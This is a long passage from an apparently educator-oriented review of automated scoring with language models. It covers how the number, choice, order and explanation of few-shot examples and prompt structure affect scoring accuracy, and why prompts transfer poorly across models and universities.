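With two examples, GPT-4o got more than 30% of criteria wrong on partly correct answers, but it marked fully correct answers almost perfectly (0.09 errors on the smoking question and none on the anaemia question). Four examples gave better results than two on both questions. Results with six to ten examples were similar, though eight did slightly worse than six.

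The best and worst answers are easier partly because a scorer can get them right without telling the criteria apart. A scorer that knew an answer's total but assigned the points to criteria at random would make no errors on a 0 or a 10, but would average five errors on an answer that deserves 5. With ten examples, GPT-4o did much better than that, with 2.40 errors on the smoking question and 2.22 on the anaemia question. It was still far worse than the second expert, who made 0.12 and 0.33. The second expert's results also show that these answers are not too ambiguous to score reliably, although the two experts had marked together before and discussed the rubric again before this test.

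GPT-5.2 was no better overall than GPT-4o when given the same number of examples. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the prompted models on the smoking question but by far the worst on the anaemia question, where it gave an average of 5.57 points to answers that deserved none. The prompts were originally written for GPT-4o, so they may have suited the other models less well.

On both questions, DictaBERT did better on average than any prompted model. Its advantage was largest on partly correct answers, while the GPT models did better on fully correct ones. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest letting a model score the clearly good and clearly bad answers and sending answers with middling predicted scores to a person. This would catch many errors, but not a partly correct answer that the model mistakes for a very good or very bad one.

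The study has no condition without examples, so it can't show how much the first two examples changed accuracy. It also doesn't report whether the models' incorrect scores were too high or too low, only how many criteria they scored incorrectly.

### Zero against five examples on the same decisions

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a prompt without scored examples to one with five. The comparison used RiceChem, which contains 1,240 answers to four college chemistry questions, with 27 yes-or-no criteria in total. Gemini-3-Flash used each prompt to make 819 held-out decisions about whether an answer met a single criterion. Its accuracy was 78.0% without examples and 80.7% with five.

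| | Right with five | Wrong with five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right with none** | 607 | 32 | 639 |
| **Wrong with none** | 54 | 126 | 180 |
| **Total** | 661 | 158 | 819 |

The examples corrected 54 decisions and spoiled 32, for a net gain of 22. McNemar's test asks whether chance could easily produce such an imbalance. It ignores the 733 decisions that stayed right or stayed wrong, because they don't favour either prompt. If the examples made no difference on average, each of the other 86 decisions would be equally likely to change in either direction, and about 43 would improve. The test statistic is

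χ² = (54 − 32)² / (54 + 32) = 484 / 86 = 5.63

Without a continuity correction, a result at least this large would occur by chance about 1.8% of the time, so the gain looks statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, lowers the statistic to 5.13, still above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

However, Rao and Callison-Burch decline to use the test because it assumes that the 86 changes are independent. The 819 decisions come from only about 121 answers, with six to eight decisions each. If the examples make the model more likely to give credit to an unusually worded answer, several decisions about that answer may change together, and those changes are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

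A common approximation corrects for this by dividing χ² by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per answer and ρ is the correlation between changes within an answer. Here m is about 6.8, so a correlation of only 0.1 would reduce χ² from 5.63 to 3.6, below the significance threshold. The true correlation is unknown, so the gain is plausible but less certain than the simple test suggests.

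A better test for data like these adds up the improvements and losses for each answer, then randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each answer's total. It repeats this thousands of times to see how often chance alone gives a net gain of at least 22. If the same student answered several questions, the totals for all of that student's answers should change sign together.

Some errors remained common even with five examples. One chemistry criterion gives credit for a partial explanation of how potential energy relates to ionization energy, and a separate criterion covers the full explanation. In another run with five examples, Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the human graders on the partial criterion for only 5 of 32 answers. In most of the disagreements, the model gave credit and the graders did not. The graders may have reserved "partial" for explanations that fell short of full, while a model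 that sees only this criterion could reasonably give credit for a full explanation too. If so, a sentence could be added to the rubric to exclude full explanations from the partial criterion.

### The first few examples

*Criteria for Demonstration Examples for LLM Assessment of Science Essays*, by Sheikhi Karizaki, Li and Passonneau, reports larger gains from a few examples. Four models judged whether middle-school students' essays on the physics of roller coasters contained each of six main ideas. GPT-4o's accuracy on 60 essays was 75.6% with no examples, 83.9% with two and 86.1% with three. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B gained 6 to 10 percentage points from three examples.

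A single example gave consistently poor results, whether or not it contained the idea. This makes sense because one example can't show both work that contains the idea and work that doesn't.

Without examples, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 were only as accurate as answering "present" every time, since the essays contained about 66% of the ideas. The reported gains are also slightly inflated because they come from the best mix of positive and negative examples at each count. But GPT-4o still reached 85.8% on 60 new essays with the best set of three, so its accuracy wasn't just due to picking examples that happened to suit the first 60.

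Habibullah and colleagues added two worked examples per question to the prompts for their two programming exams. Stronger Gemini models, rather than human graders, supplied the scores and explanations in these examples. With these examples, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B's MAE fell from 4.50 to 3.34 on the vision exam and from 11.12 to 5.84 on the machine learning exam.

Without examples, this model marked the vision exam too low and the machine learning exam far too high. The strict preamble helped only on the machine learning exam, but the examples helped on both. Scored examples from the exam itself can show a model whether to mark higher or lower, which a general instruction to be strict or lenient can't do.

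Gemini Flash-Lite's MAE on the vision exam fell only slightly, from 3.34 to 3.03, but its average mark rose by nearly 3 points out of 35, moving its bias from −1.78 to +1.09. On the machine learning exam, its MAE fell by 3.55 points among the students it scored with both prompts.

A few of the students whose work appeared in the examples were also among those scored, but leaving those students out made almost no difference. More importantly, a stronger model scored the examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much two human-scored examples would have helped.

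### When more examples make no difference or do harm

Huynh and colleagues tested larger numbers of examples, comparing three scored essays with the full set of 10 to 18 in the official scoring guide for each of their three ASAP writing tasks. The table shows Kendall's tau between the models' overall scores and the human ones.

| | GPT-4o, 10–18 examples | GPT-4o, 3 examples | Llama 3.1 70B, 10–18 examples | Llama 3.1 70B, 3 examples |
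|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (argument) | 0.437 | 0.387 | 0.576 | 0.571 |
| Task 4 (source-based) | 0.695 | 0.687 | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| Task 6 (source-based) | 0.629 | 0.644 | 0.666 | 0.680 |

GPT-4o did significantly better with the full set on tasks 1 and 4, and with three essays on task 6. Llama's results differed significantly only on task 6, where it also did better with three. All the differences are small except GPT-4o's on task 1.

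The examples for tasks 1 and 4 came with explanations of their scores, but those for task 6 did not. Perhaps GPT-4o learned more from the explanations than from the extra essays. Task 6 also has a rubric written specifically for it, so examples may add less. Three tasks are too few to separate these two possibilities. Tau measures only the order of the essays, so the comparison also can't show whether the longer sets taught the models how severe the raters were.

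Results with older models were more discouraging. In *LLMs in Short Answer Scoring*, Chamieh, Zesch and Giebermann (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three LLaMA-2 models with up to ten examples, apparently per score, since their sample prompt for a right-or-wrong question lists three correct and three wrong answers. On the ASAP short answers, GPT-4's QWK was 0.26 with no examples (on only five of the ten items) and 0.30 with three. A fine-tuned BERT model, much smaller and older, reached 0.74.

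GPT-3.5 scored answers less accurately when given more examples. On questions from the US citizenship test, its QWK fell from 0.62 with no examples to 0.32 with three. In a preliminary run on the ASAP short answers, its QWK fell from 0.15 with one example to 0.03 with ten.

Part of this decline may come from how the program extracted scores from the replies. It took the last whole number in each reply as the score, and the models sometimes repeated the scores of the examples. If a reply contained no number, the program assigned a random score. These results are useful as history, but they are weak evidence of how ten examples would affect a model from 2026.

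Newer models can still do worse with examples. Rao and Callison-Burch removed three examples from prompts for rating chatbot conversations. Without them, exact accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but rose by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each set-up only once, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested five models on classification rather than student work. Llama 3.3 70B did worse with a few examples and partly recovered with more. Someone testing such a model with only two examples might wrongly conclude that examples never help it, or might miss the drop in performance by comparing only zero examples with ten.

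### Whether examples can replace a rubric

In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can infer a teacher's standard from marked work without a detailed rubric. They used a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana with 119 students and 36 questions that required written answers. The rubrics contained 61 criteria. Six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3, scored 670 answers that teaching assistants had already marked. The researchers gave the models the rubric alone, up to ten graded examples alone, or both together.

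With only the rubric, the models were stricter than the teaching assistants and missed criteria that the assistants had credited, while with only examples they were too generous. Bias was smallest overall when the models had both. The share of criteria that they judged correctly changed little across the three versions, so accuracy alone would not have shown the shift from strict to lenient.

Examples alone worked well enough on simple questions, where most students write similar answers and a new answer is likely to resemble one in the prompt. They worked much worse on hard and open-ended questions. Poličar and colleagues suggest that answers to these questions vary too much for ten examples to cover. A rubric can include the underlying requirement, which also applies to answers nobody anticipated.

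The test may have favoured the prompts with examples. The examples came from the same 670 answers used for testing, about 19 per question, so a prompt could contain a large share of the test answers for that question. The researchers had also revised the rubrics after checking GPT-4o's scores on these answers.

Other results suggest that examples help most when the prompt lacks other information about the task. In Lee and colleagues' science tasks, four examples helped GPT-4 far more when the prompt had no item or rubric than when it had both. One of Chamieh and colleagues' datasets asks children what characters in stories and silent films are thinking, and the researchers did not have the questions to include in the prompt. On that dataset, GPT-4's QWK rose from 0.22 without examples to 0.43 with three examples per score, a much larger gain than on their other datasets.

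A specific rubric can also help more than a long list of examples. On Wei and colleagues' statistics questions, it outperformed prompts with up to 15 examples. When time is short, it therefore makes sense to write the item's criteria first, then add a few scored answers for cases the criteria leave unclear.

### Finding the point where further examples stop paying

The number of examples is easy to test because the rest of the prompt can stay fixed. A school could try 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples and score the same held-out responses each time. Each larger set should contain all the examples from the smaller ones. Otherwise, a prompt with eight examples might beat one with four only because its examples are better.

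Each number of examples should be tested with several random draws, because the choice of examples also affects accuracy. If redrawing four examples changes the mean absolute error (MAE) by about 0.1, an improvement of 0.05 from using eight is too small to act on. A sensible rule is to use the smallest number of examples whose average MAE is within this normal variation of the best average.

In Gurin Schleifer and colleagues' data, GPT-4o averaged 1.95 errors across the two questions with two examples, 1.60 with four, 1.49 with six, 1.53 with eight and 1.39 with ten. Six examples would be enough if drawing a new set typically changed these figures by 0.15, but ten would be better if it changed them by only 0.03. The researchers used one set of examples for each count, so their results don't show which is true.

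Rao and Callison-Burch also ran Gemini-3-Flash on the chemistry answers with up to 20 examples:

| Examples | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 77.2% | 79.0% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| **Cost of 819 decisions** | $0.51 | $0.77 | $0.92 | $0.84 | $1.07 |

Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points from zero to five examples and by another 0.8 from five to 20. The second gain is smaller than the 1-point range across three separate runs with five examples (80.0%, 80.7% and 81.0%). Ten examples cost less than five because the provider's discount for repeated text varied between runs.

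If about 10.5% of decisions changed, as in the comparison of zero and five examples, an improvement of 0.8 percentage points would need roughly 6,300 independent human-scored decisions just to reach statistical significance in McNemar's test. Few schools have that many, and it is rarely worth putting much effort into a gain too small to detect.

The price of extra examples depends mostly on response length and the model. Ten average-length essays from ASAP 2.0 add about 4,400 tokens to every call, while ten 50-word answers add fewer than 1,000. With five examples, Gemini-3-Flash scored each chemistry answer on all its criteria for less than a cent. With ten examples and three calls per criterion, Gurin Schleifer and colleagues spent about $1,000 to score 304 answers with both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly $1.64 per answer for each model.

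The number of human-scored responses may be the larger constraint. A response used as an example can't also be in the held-out set, because the model would see its score. If 60 responses have been scored, using 20 as examples leaves 40 for testing, or perhaps five or six at each point on a scale from 0 to 6. That is very few for checking accuracy on the middle scores, where the biology results suggest that errors are most common.

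A comparison of different numbers of examples should show the bias and average error at each human score as well as overall agreement, because four examples may be enough for very good and very bad answers but not for partly correct ones. Extra examples that reduce errors only in the middle of the scale may still be worth including, since many students near a pass mark could have scores in that range.

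If errors stay high as the number of examples grows, adding more is unlikely to fix them. The first thing to check is whether the rubric omits a convention that the human raters follow, as it may have for partial explanations in chemistry. Fine-tuning is a realistic alternative when hundreds or thousands of scored responses are available. Two examples per question lowered Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B's MAE on the vision exam to 3.34. After Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on about 3,900 graded answers from both exams, its MAE on 114 held-out vision students was 1.75.

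## Which examples to choose, how to order them and whether to explain their scores

Two prompts with the same number of scored examples can produce different scores if one contains mostly strong essays or ends with a weak one. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, favoured the answer that appeared most often among the examples (**majority label bias**) and the answer of the last example (**recency bias**).

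In their clearest demonstration, the smallest of the three GPT-3 versions they tested had to label film reviews as positive or negative after seeing four labelled examples. Reordering the same four examples could change its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. When three positive examples came first and a negative one last, the last example outweighed the other three, and the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half of them were.

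Much of the lost accuracy came from a shift towards one label rather than a failure to tell good reviews from bad. With one prompt, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive when the cut-off was a 50% probability of being positive. Raising the cut-off to 68% made 94% of its labels correct.

Zhao and colleagues measured the shift by replacing the review with "N/A". A neutral model would call this positive with a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8%. They calculated the rescaling that would bring this to 50% and applied it to the model's other answers. This method is harder to apply to rubric scoring, because an empty response earns the lowest score and so isn't neutral. A similar correction is to measure the model's bias on human-scored responses and subtract it from the model's other scores.

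### Yoshida's test on essays

In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) looked for both biases in essay scoring. The test used 72 essays from TOEFL11, 24 each rated low, medium and high. One prompt had no examples. The other 117 covered every possible sequence of one, two or three example scores, with three different sets of example essays for each sequence. Three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4 scored all 72 essays with each prompt.

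The low, medium and high examples carried scores of 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point rubric. Yoshida's regression coefficients imply the following changes in the average score when the last of three examples is a high one instead of a low one and the overall mix stays the same:

| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | +0.27 | +0.06 |
| November 2023 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| January 2024 | +0.38 | −0.03 |

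For GPT-3.5, a third of a point is enough to matter to students near a boundary. For GPT-4, the effect was close to zero.

The evidence for majority bias is weaker. Yoshida reports a significant effect in two versions of GPT-3.5, but the coefficients imply that swapping one example for another with a different score changed the average score by less than 0.1 points. In the January 2024 version, scores were slightly higher when more of the examples were low-scoring, which is the opposite of majority bias, perhaps because the essay being scored looked better beside weak ones.

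A pull towards the last example's score can also improve agreement. Ending with a low example raised QWK for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which tended to score too high, and lowered it for the November version, which tended to score too low. The strict preamble on the programming exams worked the same way. A school that picks the order with the highest QWK may therefore be correcting a bias by accident, and the correction could disappear when the provider updates the model.

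Yoshida's template also put the examples after the essay, so the model read the last example's score shortly before it answered. Most scoring prompts end with the student's response, which may weaken the effect.

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026.

### Evidence from other tasks and later studies

The closest later result comes from interviews for healthcare courses. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) had Llama 3.1 405B score transcribed answers from 1 to 7 on nine criteria. They observed that with four or more examples, the model's scores leaned heavily towards the last example's score, and concluded that three examples were the practical limit.

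Their figures don't establish that limit. Three of the four sets with four examples contained only low, only medium or only high answers, so the lack of variety may explain the poor results. The fourth set had two low answers, one medium and one high. Its QWK was 0.329, against 0.363 for the best set with three examples, but its average squared error was slightly lower (1.16 against 1.17).

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) reports majority bias in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was used to accept or reject machine-written answers to questions about videos. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the 200 answers from one dataset. The model accepted about 55% when its four examples were evenly split between acceptances and rejections, 58% when three were rejections, and 86% when three were acceptances.

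Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards accepting, so examples of acceptance strengthened that lean, while examples of rejection first had to overcome it. They tested only one set of examples for each uneven mix, and the set with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types. Still, the same jump appeared in a second dataset (83% accepted, against 63.5% for the annotators). If the effect carries over to student work, a model given mostly "yes" examples for a yes-or-no criterion could award many unearned points.

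Larger models may be less susceptible to the majority effect. In a sentiment test in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the effect shrank as models grew and after training to follow instructions. But order still matters for some newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried ten sets of examples in ten orders each on tasks such as sorting news articles and solving maths problems. Across 15 models, accuracy typically varied by about 2.0 percentage points (one standard deviation) when only the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. For GPT-5 Nano, the order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples.

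Researchers could find a good order by trying many on a separate set of labelled questions, but the best order for one maths dataset did no better than a random order on another. A long search for the ideal order is a poor use of a school's human-scored work. Rotating the examples is an easier precaution. With a low-scoring, a medium-scoring and a high-scoring example, a school can run the model three times, put a different example last each time, and average the three scores. This largely cancels a consistent bias towards the last example's score. If reversing the order hardly changes the scores in a trial, one run is enough.

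### Random examples and one for each score

The simplest method is to pick a few human-scored responses at random and use them as the examples for every student. Random selection prevents anyone from choosing examples that make the model look more accurate, but a small sample can miss a score level. If 10% of responses earn the top score, five random examples will include no top-scoring response 59% of the time.

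Choosing one example for each score avoids such gaps and keeps most of the examples from having the same score. Many scoring guides already include suitable responses, known as anchors. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood used a looser version, with a low, a medium and a high example for each criterion. Removing these examples lowered Llama 4 Maverick's average QWK from 0.638 to 0.508 on one ASAP writing task and from 0.663 to 0.503 on another.

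In the interview data, the mixed set reached 0.363, compared with 0.329 for three low-scoring examples, 0.299 for three medium-scoring ones and 0.280 for three high-scoring ones. The low-scoring examples did best of those three sets, probably because the model tended to score too high. With this model, all four sets did better than the prompt without examples (0.215).

With only one example per score, a single response has to represent every kind of work that earns that score. A rubric may give 0 to work that is blank, copied, off topic or in another language. If the only example with a 0 is a copied text, it gives little information about how to score the other kinds.

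The choice of example essays matters fairly little, at least for yes-or-no decisions. Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues gave GPT-4o 60 different sets of three essays, two that contained an idea and one that didn't, and the results were fairly consistent across sets. Essays that lacked the idea worked about equally well whether they were ordinary student work or good essays from which the researchers had deleted the relevant sentence. Deleting a sentence is therefore an easy way to produce an example that lacks the idea.

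The best mix in that study was two essays with the idea for every one without it, which matched the proportions in the data. The match may be a coincidence, and copying last year's proportions into the prompt could bias this year's scores towards them. I would start with an even mix unless a test favours another.

If a prompt has room for only one scored answer, a full-mark answer may be the best choice. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models judged machine-written text more accurately with a full-mark reference than with a lower-scoring one. In Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues' tests on student essays, though, a single example worked poorly.

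### Choosing the most similar responses

Retrieval picks examples separately for each student response. A program turns every response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. It then finds the scored responses whose embeddings are closest to that of the response being scored and puts them in the prompt.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2025) compared retrieving examples with selecting them at random on three sets of short answers. The table gives GPT-4o's root mean squared error on a scale of 0 to 100. This measure resembles MAE but gives large errors more weight.

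| Dataset | No examples | Five random | Five most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (data structures) | 20.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| SAF (communication networks) | 26.8 | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| SciEntsBank (science) | 31.8 | 28.0 | 25.2 |

Random examples produced more than half of the total improvement on each dataset, and retrieval added the rest. The same was true of GPT-4. The reasoning model o1-preview did slightly worse with retrieval than with random examples on SAF (17.5 against 16.6), although this test covered only 200 answers.

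These prompts contained no rubric and no model answer, so the examples had to convey the entire standard. The gain could be smaller with a good rubric. The method also searched many scored answers, roughly 30 per question in the Texas data and over 200 in SAF. If a teacher has marked only 15 answers, the closest one may not be very similar to the answer being scored.

Retrieval did worse than a fixed set on the interviews. Three similar responses gave a QWK of 0.292, against 0.363 for the fixed low, medium and high examples. About 85% of the human scores were 4, 5 or 6, so the search mostly returned good answers and the model didn't get examples from across the scale. Replacing just one of the fixed examples with a similar response at the same level gave a QWK of 0.329, better than retrieving all three but still below the fixed set. Searching separately within each score level, as one of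 the Austrian runs did, also keeps examples from across the scale.

Choosing examples by their similarity to a student's answer can also turn up ones that share its topic but deserve the opposite score. In an early experiment, Huynh, Guerin and Callwood found that embeddings grouped sentences about walking towards a grieving friend with sentences about walking away.

Each student also faces a slightly different standard. If two equally good answers use different vocabulary, the program might retrieve examples scored by a lenient rater for one and by a strict rater for the other, and give the two students different scores. The program should record which examples it used for each student, since nobody can investigate an appeal without them.

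Retrieval also makes leaks into the test data more likely. If the response being scored is in the example pool, the search will return it first. An earlier draft by the same student is nearly as bad. The safest approach is to divide the students, rather than the responses, into an example pool and a held-out set before building anything. Identical short answers from different students are legitimate examples, but they make the test overestimate accuracy if the pool used in practice will be smaller.

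### Adding examples to correct errors

A person can also choose examples after seeing where the model goes wrong. Cohn, Rayala and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and sixth-grade science work on rainfall and water runoff in *A Theory of Adaptive Scaffolding for LLM-Based Pedagogical Agents* (2025). They ran the prompt on 20 trial responses, looked for recurring mistakes, then clarified the rubric or added examples to correct them. They ignored isolated errors to avoid tailoring the prompt to a few students.

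They tested each stage of the prompt on 50 other responses per task. The table gives QWK, with exact agreement in brackets.

| Prompt | Science concepts | Debugging code | Engineering design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.913 (62%) | 0.923 (72%) | 0.897 (82%) |
| Two examples, scores only | 0.936 (68%) | 0.945 (74%) | 0.807 (78%) |
| Same two examples, explained | 0.960 (72%) | 0.961 (78%) | 0.849 (78%) |
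| Corrections after the trial run | not needed | not needed | 0.906 (86%) |

Only the engineering task showed recurring errors. The corrections raised its QWK from 0.849 to 0.906, but the prompt without examples had already reached 0.897. The final prompt matched the human score on 43 of 50 responses, two more than the first prompt. The corrections combined new rubric wording with an extra example, and either could have helped.

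The method is still attractive because it needs few examples and aims them at known problems. The main risk is that someone will study the errors on the held-out set and add examples to fix them. Agreement on that set will then rise whether or not the prompt has improved for new students. The responses used to find errors therefore have to come from outside the held-out set.

### Explaining an example's score

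A scored example can include an explanation of its score, for instance that a story uses dialogue and has a clear ending but has too many errors for the top score. Without an explanation, the model has to infer why the response earned its score.

The middle rows of the table are a rare direct comparison, because the two examples stayed the same and only the explanations changed. QWK rose by 0.016 to 0.042 across the three tasks. Exact agreement rose by two responses out of 50 on two tasks and not at all on the third. With so few responses, the gains could be due to chance. In Lee and colleagues' older science tests with GPT-4, adding human-written reasoning to four examples made almost no difference.

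Explained examples may work partly because the model tends to imitate their format, so it may give its own reasons before the score. An explanation written after the scoring can mislead if it gives a reason the raters didn't use, so the raters' own notes are safer.

### The evidence-centred design experiment

In October 2026, Xiong, Tang and colleagues reported a much larger gain in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*. They built scoring prompts using evidence-centred design, a method for developing tests. The designer states what claim about a student a score should support, what in the student's work counts as evidence for that claim, and what kind of task brings out that evidence.

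The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 500 narratives from each of grades 6, 7 and 8 on a scale of 0 to 4. The sixth-graders had read a story told by a babysitter and rewritten it from another character's point of view. The researchers wrote three kinds of prompt (no examples, five examples, and a request for step-by-step reasoning), each in a plain and a structured version. All six prompts included the item and the full rubric.

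The structured versions added several things at once:

- A definition of the skill and the grade level, with an instruction to ignore anything outside them.
- A procedure in which the model first checks the conditions for a 0, then finds evidence and matches it to a score.
- Warnings about copied text, length and language errors.
- An output format that puts the evidence and the rationale before the score.

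The structured prompt with examples also explained each example's score. For the story that earned a 3, it described the dialogue, inner thoughts and clear sequence of events, then explained why the story did not earn a 4.

The next table gives QWK for grades 6, 7 and 8 in that order.

| | No examples | Five examples, scores only | Five examples, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt** | 0.626, 0.635, 0.639 | 0.700, 0.691, 0.710 | not tested |
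| **Structured prompt** | 0.679, 0.727, 0.706 | not tested | 0.814, 0.845, 0.886 |

Exact agreement rose by 17 to 26 percentage points between the plain and structured prompts with examples. Even if all five examples had been among the 500 test essays, that leak would account for at most one point of the rise.

Without examples, the structure raised QWK by 0.05 to 0.09. With examples, changing from the plain to the structured prompt raised it by 0.11 to 0.18, but that change also added explanations of the scores. The extra gain may come from the explanations, or the structure may help the model make better use of any examples. Nobody can tell which, because the experiment didn't test the plain prompt with explained examples or the structured prompt with unexplained ones. It also didn't test the several parts of the structure separately.

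The sixth-grade sample had 100 essays at each human score, and the table shows how many of them the model scored correctly.

| Human score | Plain, no examples | Plain, five examples | Structured, no examples | Structured, five explained examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 62 |
| 1 | 75 | 65 | 76 | 59 |
| 2 | 75 | 61 | 82 | 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 55 | 44 | 61 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 40 |

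Most of the improvement is at the two ends of the scale. Both prompts with examples included a copied text that had earned a 0. Neither this example without an explanation nor the structured prompt's rule about copying did much to help the model recognise other essays that deserved a 0. The example, the rule and the explanation together nearly doubled the number of these essays it scored correctly. This fits the idea that the explanation connects the rule to real student work, but doesn't prove it.

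The table also gives indirect evidence that the model was not strongly biased towards the last example's score. The five examples were ordered from a score of 0 to a score of 4, but the model gave a 4 to only two of the 500 essays when the plain prompt included them. I would still avoid a rising order with this model, because *ABCD* (2026) found that GPT-OSS explicitly uses patterns in the examples' answers when it reasons about multiple-choice questions.

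The plain request for reasoning did worst, with QWKs of 0.500, 0.524 and 0.547. It asked the model to assess clarity, development, organisation and language before scoring. Across the three grades, the model gave a score of 2 to about 59% of essays, while human raters gave it to only 20%. Perhaps the generic steps drew the model's attention away from the rubric, in which language errors are one of eight features. Adding the same steps to the structured prompt also lowered QWK, by 0.03 to 0.11. GPT-OSS-120B already reasons before it answers, so asking it to reason added little.

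Even the best prompt had a lower QWK than the two human raters, whose QWK was between 0.94 and 0.96 on the full pools of essays. The gap may be wider than it looks, because a sample with equal numbers of essays at each score tends to raise QWK. The results come from one model and one writing task per grade.

Anyone with a few hundred human-scored responses can test the two missing combinations, which are a plain prompt with explained examples and a structured prompt with unexplained ones. If the first does about as well as the structured prompt with explained examples, the extra instructions aren't worth maintaining. If the second does as well, nobody needs to write explanations for every new item.

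## Why a prompt that works for one model or institution may fail for another

Xiong and colleagues' structured prompt worked well with one open model and one writing task per grade. A school that copied it would probably use a different model, different tasks and different raters. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a good prompt transfers by running the same set of prompts on three models and on work from three UK universities.

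GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 153 undergraduate psychology essays that university staff had already marked on the UK scale of 0 to 100, where 70 and above is a First. The prompts contained no scored examples. They differed in three ways, with three options for each:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rubric detail** | No rubric | Grade boundaries with a short description of each | Full rubric |
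| **Expected marks** | Nothing | The share of essays that get each grade | The same, plus a warning that language models bunch marks in the middle |
| **Procedure** | Give a mark directly | Judge each criterion, then give one mark | Choose the degree class, then a mark within it |

Combining the options in every possible way gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 prompts, and each model marked the essays with all 27.

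### The best and worst combinations

Corsi and colleagues compared the prompts by root mean squared error (RMSE), which squares the gap between the model's mark and the human mark for each essay, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMSE = √( Σ(model mark − human mark)² / n )

If a model is off by 2, 2, 2 and 10 marks on four essays, its MAE is 4 but its RMSE is √(112/4) = 5.3, because squaring gives the one large miss more weight.

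A useful baseline is the RMSE from giving every student the average mark. This equals the standard deviation of the human marks, so it is low when most students get similar marks.

| University | Best combination | Worst combination | Average mark for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini) | 10.94 (Claude) | 6.95 |
| B | 9.74 (GPT) | 13.89 (Gemini) | 11.44 |
| C | 6.40 (Gemini) | 10.19 (Claude) | 7.02 |

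At every university, the best combination did better than the baseline and the worst did clearly worse. But at each one, the best and worst results came from different models, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the gap of about 5 points at university A. When the essays from all three universities were pooled, changing the prompt shifted RMSE by at most 3.3 points for any one model.

The results also rest on few essays. Corsi and colleagues put the number at about 50 per university, but their later and larger paper, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, gives 27 for Cambridge, 92 for Manchester Metropolitan and 34 for Nottingham. University A must be Cambridge, because its reported percentages fit only the 27-essay sample. The best combination there put 20 essays (74.1%) in the right degree class, and the worst put 13 (48.1%). The researchers also picked the best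 and worst combinations using the same essays on which they report the errors, which exaggerates the gap.

A model that ranks essays perfectly but marks every essay 10 points too low has an RMSE of 10. An RMSE above the baseline therefore doesn't prove Corsi and colleagues' conclusion that a bad prompt can make a model's marks uninformative.

### Which part of the prompt mattered

Each model has 27 RMSE values, one per prompt. For each of the three choices, η² is the share of the variance in those values that the choice explains.

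Suppose nine prompts without a rubric have an average RMSE of 9, nine with the short version of the rubric also average 9, and nine with the full rubric average 12. The overall average is 10. The squared distances of the three group averages from 10, each counted nine times, add up to 9 × (1² + 1² + 2²) = 54. If the squared distances of all 27 individual values from 10 add up to 90, rubric detail explains 54/90 = 60% of the variance.

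The actual shares were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric detail | not significant | not significant | 57% (29–78) |
| Expected marks | 24% (3–48) | not significant | not significant |
| Procedure | 32% (6–56) | 35% (8–60) | not significant |

The intervals are so wide that the exact percentages mean little. The evidence is stronger for the general pattern, in which different models respond to different parts of the prompt.

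A procedure can also explain a large share of the variation in a model's accuracy and still have little effect, if that variation is small. According to the larger paper, GPT's RMSE on the pooled essays stayed between 8.8 and 9.5 whichever prompt it received, so even a procedure that explained a third of that variation hardly changed the accuracy of its marks. Gemini's RMSE ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 and Claude's from 10.5 to 11.7. Claude was therefore less accurate with its best prompt than GPT was with its worst, and someone improving a prompt for Claude would have gained more by switching to GPT.

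The larger paper analysed the same trial again, this time essay by essay and with a correction for the number of tests. Gemini's sensitivity to the rubric and Claude's to the procedure held up, but the effect of procedure on GPT was no longer significant. The paper also gives the direction of the effects:

- The full rubric raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks and made almost no difference to Claude or GPT. (An older Gemini Flash model also got worse with more rubric detail in Yoshida's test, though two cases are too few to call it a family trait.)
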